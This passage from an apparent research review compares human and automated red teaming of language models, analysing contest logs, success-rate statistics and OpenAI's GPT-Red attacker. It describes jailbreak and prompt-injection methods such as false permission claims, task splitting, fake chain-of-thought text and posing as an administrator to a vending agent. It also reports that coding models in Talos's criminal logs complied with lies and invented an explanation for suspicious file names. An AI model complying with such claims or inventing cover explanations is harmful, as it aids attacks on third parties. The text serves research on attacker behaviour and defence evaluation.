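A user-challenge pair counted as automated if it included any automated session. Of these pairs, 69.5 per cent ended in a solution, compared with 47.6 per cent of manual pairs. The rate was 76.9 per cent for pairs with only automated sessions and 63.1 per cent for pairs that mixed both approaches. The paper's statement that 5.2 per cent of users used automation appears to confuse users with pairs, since 347 of the 6,627 pairs were automated, which is 5.2 per cent.

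The paper also gives an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual session. But 868 sessions of that size would contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice as many as the whole log. The averages do fit if they are per pair, because 347 × 472.5 + 6,280 × 8.0 is about 214,200, almost exactly the total. Read this way, they allow a second comparison:

| | Automated pairs | Manual pairs |
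|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 347 | 6,280 |
| Solved | 241 (69.5%) | 2,992 (47.6%) |
| Estimated attempts | 164,000 | 50,200 |
| Attempts per solved pair | about 680 | about 17 |

Automation did better per pair, but people working by hand needed about one-fortieth as many messages per solution. This difference matters to a defender who can limit how many messages an account sends.

Neither comparison shows what automation would do for a given person, because people chose whether to use it. Those who can write a program to attack a model probably know more to begin with. They may also write one only after easier approaches have failed, in which case automation would be used mostly on the harder challenges. Automated pairs still had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, so the mix of challenges is unlikely to explain the whole gap. However, some challenges had only one or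 two automated solutions.

The classification method adds another bias. Sessions of ten or fewer messages counted as manual, so the manual group includes casual visitors who tried a few things and left, while the automated group consists of people who cared enough to keep going. This difference could produce a large gap between the groups even if automation didn't help. A fairer analysis would start when a user first automated and compare that user with others still trying the same challenge by hand.

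The paper reports that manual solutions were 5.2 times faster than automated ones, but its medians of 1.5 minutes for manual solutions and 11.6 for automated ones give a ratio of 7.7. Rounding could move this only between about 7.5 and 8.0. The text also gives a manual solving time of 167 minutes for a challenge called popcorn, but the table of results lists no manual solutions to it.

Whatever the right number is, it is weak evidence about whether people find ideas faster than programs do. Mulla and colleagues point out that someone who solves a challenge by hand in 90 seconds has no reason to automate it. The ten-message rule would put most such quick solutions in the manual group anyway. The researchers also measured time from the first submission to the successful one, including breaks and, for users who began by hand and then wrote a program, the time spent writing it.

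### Games and competitions

Researchers have collected attacks on a large scale since at least 2022, when Ganguli and colleagues published Anthropic's study with crowdworkers. Feffer and colleagues note that the instructions gave the workers no worked examples of attacks, so they had to use their own judgement. HackAPrompt, a competition with thousands of participants, followed in 2023, as did Tensor Trust.

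Tensor Trust's log is especially useful for studying how attacks spread, because players could read every attack on their own account. Chen and colleagues analysed 563,349 records covering eight months. For each attack a player received, they picked up to five comparison attacks, which had been sent to similar accounts in the previous 24 hours but not to that player. Players used 10 per cent of the attacks that had beaten them within a week, compared with 0.03 per cent of the comparison attacks.

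Attacks that players had received before first using them made up 8.9 per cent of the attacks analysed but 23.2 per cent of the successful ones. They succeeded 16.4 per cent of the time, compared with 4.1 per cent for attacks that the attacker was the first in the game to use.

Hobbyists had told interviewers that they borrowed freely, and this log indicates how often people copy and how well copying works. It can also reveal borrowing that people have forgotten, which a think-aloud session would miss. The game recorded that an attack had reached an account, but not whether the owner had read it.

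Later competitions show how much a success rate can depend on who counts as a participant. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, report that about 98 per cent of active players in a ten-day contest completed the first task and about 34 per cent completed the last. Only 217 of the 504 registrants were active, so about 42 per cent of all registrants completed the first task and about 15 per cent completed the last.

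Other recent competitions have targeted agents, AI systems that can take actions such as editing code or managing email. Zou and colleagues published results from one in 2025. Dziemian and colleagues ran another, in which 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by hiding instructions in material that an agent would read, such as an email or a web page. The instructions had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it in its reply to the user. Participants could try an attack in a chat, see what happened and decide whether to submit it for judging.

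Participants made 271,588 chats and 67,634 submissions, and 8,648 attacks succeeded, or 3.2 per cent of chats and 12.8 per cent of submissions. The submissions also give a sign of what participants thought of their own attempts, which most logs lack. About seven in eight submissions failed, so participants often misjudged an attack or submitted one they doubted would work.

Similar attacks in a log may also come from one person rather than from many people who found the same weakness. In this dataset, a single participant wrote a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

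### Logs that criminals left behind

In August 2026, Cisco Talos, a cyberattack research group, described prompt logs and other files from computers on which attackers had used AI tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The attackers had accidentally exposed the files online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

Talos found that the attackers usually just claimed to have permission, and the model complied. It found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate tricks. The attackers said they owned the equipment, or that the work was for a security competition or a bug bounty, a scheme in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. Some split a task into harmless-looking parts or saved a standing claim of permission in files that the tool would read again in later sessions.

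One operator wanted to send emails to millions of old addresses to find out which still worked. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up. The operator replied, without evidence, that they were former users of the operator's site, and the model dropped its objection. It also made up an explanation for file names that suggested otherwise. Models sometimes kept refusing. One refused to continue despite another operator's lengthy arguments, but by then it had already built the basic attack tool.

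These records fit the idea that people who only want the output use the first method that works. The enthusiasts whom Inie and colleagues interviewed invented worlds, switched genres and saw themselves as something like alchemists. A theory based on these enthusiasts may exaggerate how much imagination an attack requires, and a defender who relies on it may spend too much time testing safeguards against elaborate fiction and too little testing them against plain lies.

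The difference may also come from the task. Many people use coding tools to test systems they own, so a claim of permission is believable there, but it would be much less persuasive from someone asking for racist jokes. Enthusiasts may also prefer difficult targets, because a request that works at once gives them little to explore or post about.

People who leave their logs exposed are also unlikely to be the most careful criminals. Talos gives no total number of attackers or prompts, so its "most of the time" can't be turned into a rate, and its researchers could not always tell criminals from testers who really had permission. Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* (2026) describes jailbreak attempts and repeatedly revised prompts in logs from an intrusion campaign against government-related bodies, so at least some attackers do more than claim permission.

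### Why people typed it, and why they stopped

Message logs show how often and exactly when people try to defeat safeguards, including when they fail. They also cover people who would never volunteer for a study. But they leave out most of what researchers could learn by asking people what they intended, which ideas they rejected, what outside sources inspired them and why they stopped.

*RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) gives a measure of how hard it is to infer intent from a conversation. It uses 609 conversations with Luda, a Korean social chatbot, that users had posted on a fan forum. For an earlier study, three Korean speakers had sorted the conversations by purpose, such as running a technical test or trying to extract private information. Their agreement was 0.604 on a version of kappa for several coders, and Choi and colleagues left out 30 further conversations on which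 the three could not agree. In 300 of the 609, the user was just chatting.

GPT-4 chose the same purpose as the human coders in only 38 per cent of cases, even though it also had the titles that users had given their posts. Labelling every conversation "no test" would have been right 49 per cent of the time. GPT-4 tended to label conversations as tests when the coders did not. Newer models may do much better, but a researcher who relied on a model with this bias would overestimate how many users attack chatbots.

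The reason an attacker gives in the log may not be the real one, because it is addressed to the model and may be part of the attack. One operator in the Talos files repeatedly described the work as a security competition, while the targets included live surveillance cameras. The wording of a successful message can also be ambiguous. In one automated session on Crucible, the 614th attempt succeeded with a message that misspelt the name of a hidden database table. Mulla and colleagues present the misspelling as a product of systematic search, but it could also have been a typing error.

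They contrast that session with one in which a user obtained a flag in 12 attempts by asking for a riddle, and attribute this success to human creativity. The user may well have invented the approach, but may also have read about it somewhere. In Tensor Trust, 13.8 per cent of successful attacks used a text that somebody else had used earlier, although the attacker had never received it or anything similar in the game. The texts were at least 40 characters long, so many attackers had probably copied them from a source outside the game, which the log doesn't record.

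Tensor Trust captures some ideas that other logs would miss, because it recorded 96,379 tests that players ran against their own defences and 51,326 in a practice area. Some of these were presumably attacks that players tried and decided not to use on anyone.

Researchers can't tell from Crucible's log why the 41.1 per cent of users who never solved a challenge stopped trying. In one of the Talos cases, a model refused to help an attacker look for weaknesses in an app, so the attacker switched to an uncensored model, which did the work. In the first model's log, it would look as though the safeguard had made the attacker give up.

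## Automated red teaming compared with human attackers

Records of automated attacks usually show why each one stopped, either because it succeeded or because it used up the attempts its operator allowed. This makes programs easier to study than a human attacker who stops without explanation. By 2026, programs had also overtaken people at some kinds of attack, but the size of their lead is hard to establish because published comparisons have seldom tested both under the same conditions.

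### The loop

In most automated red teaming, one model writes an attack, the target replies, a judge scores the reply, and the attacking model uses the score to write its next attempt. Against the bakery's assistant, the first attempt might ask for the cake's name and score 1 out of 10 for a flat refusal. A later attempt framed as a story might score 4 because the reply mentions icing, so the attacking model would develop the story further. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues treat human red teaming as another version of this loop, with a person doing the writing and revising.

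In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) gave an attacking model a fixed number of tries at each task. The model broke more tasks when it could read each reply before writing the next attack than when it made all its tries independently, and the advantage was clearest when it had many tries.

The judge is a common source of error. When the target is an agent, a reply that appears to comply doesn't establish that the agent did anything, as *GreyZone* (2026) points out, and the reply may not mention something the agent did do. Judges can also be more lenient towards one kind of attack than another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, express the effect as

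measured rate = (share of successes recognised × true rate) + (share of failures passed as successes × (1 − true rate)).

A judge can be equally accurate for two attackers and still make one look more successful. Suppose a program and a person each succeed in half their attempts. If the judge counts 90 per cent of the program's successes and 30 per cent of its failures as successes, the program's measured success rate is 60 per cent. If the figures for the person are 76 and 16 per cent, the person's measured rate is 46 per cent, although the judge is right 80 per cent of the time in both cases. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that something similar happens with attacks that end in strings of nonsense characters, because a judge can misclassify the muddled replies they produce.

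People rarely write such strings, which take a computer to find. One well-known method uses 256,000 queries (500 rounds of 512) to refine a string of 20 tokens, the chunks of text that models read. Programs also let a researcher spend the same effort on every task and repeat the whole experiment with nothing carried over from the first run.

### A crowd against an algorithm

Nasr and colleagues wanted to show that researchers had been testing defences too gently. They took 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero, and broke most of them more than 90 per cent of the time by adapting the attack to the defence. They also ran a contest with over 500 participants, which let them compare people with one of their algorithms.

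The comparison covers 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the algorithm attempted. In each, an AI agent with a particular defence carried out an office or travel task, and the attacker hid text in something the agent would read. The algorithm kept a collection of candidate attacks, had a language model vary the promising ones, and stopped after 800 queries per scenario. It succeeded in 69 per cent of the scenarios, while at least one contestant succeeded in every scenario.

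Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The algorithm succeeded in 20 of them (69 per cent), and two of the three people did worse. The third succeeded in 75 per cent, which isn't a whole number of scenarios but is closest to 22, so this person was probably two scenarios ahead of the algorithm. That lead is too small to show that this person was the better attacker, because the algorithm had one run at each scenario and its results vary a good deal between runs.

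The prizes gave people a reason to persist. First place paid $8,000 and seventh paid $250, on top of the $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge. A successful submission scored 5,000 points minus the number of tokens it used, which the organisers hoped would keep people looking for new solutions. This scoring rule can't have inflated the crowd's perfect record, since one success per scenario was enough, but it may have led some people to pass over longer attacks that would have worked.

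### What pooling does to a success rate

If each of 300 people independently has a 1 per cent chance of breaking a scenario, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.95.

The crowd succeeds 95 per cent of the time, although on average 297 of its 300 members fail. It would have an even chance of breaking all 29 scenarios if each member had a success rate of only about 1.24 per cent per scenario. A person with that rate would break, on average, about a third of one scenario across the whole set. The real crowd contained much stronger attackers than this, but its 100 per cent success rate doesn't prove that it did.

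The calculation assumes that people fail independently. If they all start with the same well-known trick, they will tend to fail together, and adding more people will help less than the formula predicts.

In the prompt injection contest run by Dziemian and colleagues, only 0.5 per cent of about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but the successful attempts broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35 per cent.

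Pooling results also makes automated attackers look more successful. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025), four models tried to talk nine others into answering 70 harmful requests in ten-turn conversations. The headline success rate of 97 per cent means that for 68 of the 70 requests, at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target produced an answer with the maximum harm score. Against Claude 4 Sonnet, the most resistant target, the four attackers together obtained such an answer for two requests.

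Success that comes from repeating a plain request can be mistaken for skill. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to an older model, Llama 2, 50 times each, with its settings adjusted to make the replies more varied. The model answered 83 per cent of the requests at least once. In an earlier evaluation, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88 per cent on the same model with about as many tries, though under a different judge. Researchers should check how often repetition alone succeeds before they credit a human or automated attacker with ingenuity.

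Pooling results from many people is the right way for a company to find out whether any of a million strangers will get past its safeguards, but not whether a person attacks better than a program.

### Why Crucible seemed to show the opposite

On Crucible, 69.5 per cent of automated efforts solved their challenge, compared with 47.6 per cent of manual ones. Mulla and colleagues counted each person's work on each challenge separately, whereas the contest's 100 per cent counts everybody's work together, so the two results need not conflict. If two manual users on Crucible tried the same challenge independently, the chance that at least one would solve it would be 1 − 0.524², or about 73 per cent, which is higher than the automated rate. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because people tend to fail on the same hard challenges, but a few more users would make up for that.

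Automation also differed between the two studies. More than half of Crucible's automated efforts included manual sessions, and a person decided when to use a program and what it should do. Mulla and colleagues therefore compared people who used a tool with people who did not, while Nasr and colleagues compared a crowd with a program working alone. A program can help a typical individual even if a large crowd finds attacks that one run of a program misses. The contest's individual results fit this reading, since the algorithm beat two of the three people who attempted everything.

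A fair comparison would give both sides the same conditions. In the contest, they differed in several ways:

| | People | Search algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Varied by person and scenario | Up to 800 queries per scenario |
| Fresh starts | Often hundreds of people per scenario | One run |
| Information | Model names hidden, no notice of defences | For filters, the filter's verdict and confidence after each attempt |
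| Goal in the contest | Hijack the agent, let it finish the user's task and keep the text short | Hijack the agent |
| Money | $14,600 for the top seven, plus prizes for short prompts | Computing costs |

The number of times the algorithm is restarted may matter most. If each run had an independent 69 per cent chance of success in each scenario, two runs would break 90 per cent of the scenarios and three would break 97 per cent. These figures are too optimistic because some scenarios are harder than others, but Nasr and colleagues expect that several runs would help considerably. More attempts within one run would probably help less, because the search usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries. A researcher comparing the algorithm with human attackers therefore has to match both the number of attempts per run and the number of runs.

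A program can send hundreds of messages while a person thinks about one, so comparing them over equal time favours the program, while comparing them over equal attempts favours the person. A researcher could reasonably report both, along with the cost of each success. The researcher could then compare one person with one run, and ten people with ten runs, using the same instructions and feedback.

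### The position in 2026

Human attackers used to have an advantage over automated ones. Around the time of GPT-4, OpenAI wrote that automated red teamers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that did not work. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) describes how expert red teamers used whole conversations to get past defences that researchers had mostly tested with single messages. It also warns against comparing some of its automated results directly with the human ones.

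Automated red teaming then improved quickly. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites a benchmark in which leading models solved up to 61 per cent of 70 attack challenges and were over 5,000 times as efficient as people on difficult ones.

The newest direct comparison involves GPT-Red, an attacking model that OpenAI described in July 2026. OpenAI trained it against a group of defending models that were learning at the same time, rewarding GPT-Red for successful attacks and the defenders for resisting them and completing their original task. The researchers then tested it against GPT-5.1 in a copy of the contest run by Dziemian and colleagues, using scenarios that were not in its training. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), it succeeded in 84 per cent of scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for people.

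GPT-5.5, an ordinary model, roughly matched people when it wrote a single attack without access to the target, and did better when it could test its drafts. The best automated attacker is now well ahead of people at prompt injection, nine months after Nasr and colleagues found that a crowd could beat an algorithm.

The size of GPT-Red's lead over human attackers depends on what the human success rate of 13 per cent measures. Wallace and colleagues call the results average success rates, and say that they replaced the human-written attack in each scenario with one from a model. This suggests that the human figure measures single attacks rather than a crowd's combined success. If each human attack has a 13 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one of 13 independent attacks will work is 84 per cent, which equals GPT-Red's result. People had also had less practice against GPT-5.1,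 which joined the original contest only in its second main wave and received fewer attempts than any other model.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6. When the researchers replayed the contest's human attacks against the new model, none worked, while GPT-Red still succeeded in just under 4 per cent of its attempts. The comparison is uneven because GPT-Red could adapt to GPT-5.6, while the people had written their attacks for older models. Nasr and colleagues criticise tests that reuse a fixed set of old attacks, because such tests can make a defence look stronger than it is. Researchers would have to let people attack GPT-5.6 themselves to find out how they compare with GPT-Red.

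How automated red teaming compares with human attackers is less clear for jailbreaks, the subject of most studies of human attackers. Wallace and colleagues write that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, images and multi-turn attacks, and that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that it would not. The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* reports that human testers still catch things GPT-Red misses.

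### Whether the attacks are original

Nasr and colleagues looked through their algorithm's attacks and noticed no completely new strategy. The algorithm had tried different encodings, languages, formats and disguises, all of which were already in the research literature or online. Some readers may conclude that algorithms recombine existing strategies and that new ones come from people.

The evidence for that is weak. The researchers say they made this observation "at a glance", and they describe no codebook or independent coders. The observation concerns one algorithm, which had no special instructions to be original. The standard is also very high, since it requires a strategy that nobody had ever published. Most of the human attacks might have failed it too, but the researchers do not report how many would have met it. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, nearly all the experts imitated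 existing prompts.

The observation is also about strategies, but much of an attacker's inventiveness may lie in fitting a known strategy to an unfamiliar obstacle. One of the 12 defences runs the agent a second time on a harmless task and checks whether it still takes the same actions. Given a description of this defence, the algorithm quickly produced an attack that behaved differently in the two runs. Conditional instructions are an old idea, but this use of them was effective and specific to the problem.

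OpenAI says that an early version of GPT-Red discovered a "novel class" of attack, "Fake Chain of Thought", which presents the target with text that looks like its own earlier reasoning. The company reports that the attack worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95 per cent of the time. Yet Dziemian and colleagues had found people using a strategy with the same name in a contest they published in March 2026. They counted it 13,878 times, and it had the highest success rate of their 27 strategies. Wallace and colleagues say that the attack was new when GPT-Red found it and that another team discovered it at about the same time.

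Nobody can settle who was first without dates for the first uses, and the two versions may differ in their details. The record supports the claim that GPT-Red reached the idea through its own training and that the idea surprised the company defending against it. Psychologists would normally give a person credit for that, as they would the novices who arrived unaided at approaches already circulating online. The idea can reasonably be called creative by the standard of originality plus effectiveness, though it was perhaps not new to the world.

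The variety of a program's attacks depends partly on its training and instructions. In early experiments against a single defender, the attacking models often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders with different weaknesses produced more variety. Hagendorff and colleagues found that their attacking models mostly used the persuasive strategies listed in their instructions, and concluded that they showed "little additional creativity". But a model that uses the strategies it was given is doing what it was asked to do. The students in South Korea who kept returning to their strategy card did much the same.

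A better test would give people and programs the same targets, information and number of attempts. Coders would then label the mixed attacks without knowing whether a person or a program wrote each one. They could also score each strategy for rarity and success, and check whether any that seemed new had already appeared in a dated collection of earlier attacks.

An attack doesn't always need to be original to succeed. GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut a price to 50 cents, order an expensive item and cancel another customer's order by posing as a trusted administrator. Cisco Talos found much the same kind of lie in criminals' logs.

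### Using models to stand in for people

A program's success at attacking a model doesn't explain why a person would try. A search algorithm needs no motivation to make its 800th query, so its persistence doesn't show when a bored or frustrated person would stop. Its first message depends on its training and instructions, whereas most novices in the experiment by Yu and colleagues began by asking directly for what they wanted. A program working alone also doesn't read forums or copy rivals' attacks, so it can't show how ideas spread between people, as they did in Tensor Trust.

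Some researchers hope to fill these gaps by instructing models to behave like human attackers. Simulations expose no one to distressing material and allow comparisons that would otherwise need more than a thousand people per group, as Feffer and colleagues did with different sets of instructions. Researchers can also give every simulated attacker the same starting information and change one thing at a time. At the very least, simulation is a cheap way to find faults in a task or codebook before recruiting anyone.

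The danger is that the results will describe the model. Stopping behaviour is a good example, because Hagendorff and colleagues gave their four attacking models the same instructions and saw very different behaviour:

| Attacking model | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Withdrew after a success, sometimes on ethical grounds, or began summarising the answers |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Often thanked the target and asked nothing more |
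| Grok 3 Mini | Kept asking for further detail |
| Qwen3 235B | Often revealed its tactics, or confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak |

Conclusions about when attackers stop may depend on which model plays the attacker. A researcher who used Gemini 2.5 Flash might conclude that attackers stop once they have enough, while one who used Grok 3 Mini might conclude that success leads them to seek more. The first conclusion is consistent with interviews in which hobbyists said they stopped when the output seemed good enough. But people and models can stop for different reasons, since a person may simply be interrupted, while DeepSeek-R1 sometimes stopped because its own safety training made it refuse to continue.

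A model that matches people's success rate may still be a poor substitute for them. GPT-5.5 roughly equalled human attackers with its single attempts, but it may have succeeded in different scenarios and by different means. A thousand runs of one model also aren't equivalent to a thousand people, because the runs share the same training and probably many of the same tendencies. Telling each run to play someone of a different age or profession doesn't give it the experience that would make such a person act differently.

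Researchers can test a simulation before relying on it. They could ask a model to play novices facing a new task, record its predictions, and then give the task to real novices. The simulation should reproduce the real novices' first messages, the order in which they try strategies and when they stop, as well as how often they succeed. The human results must be unpublished at the time of the test, since the model may otherwise have been trained on them. If the simulation passes, researchers would still need to check it against people when the target or the task changes.
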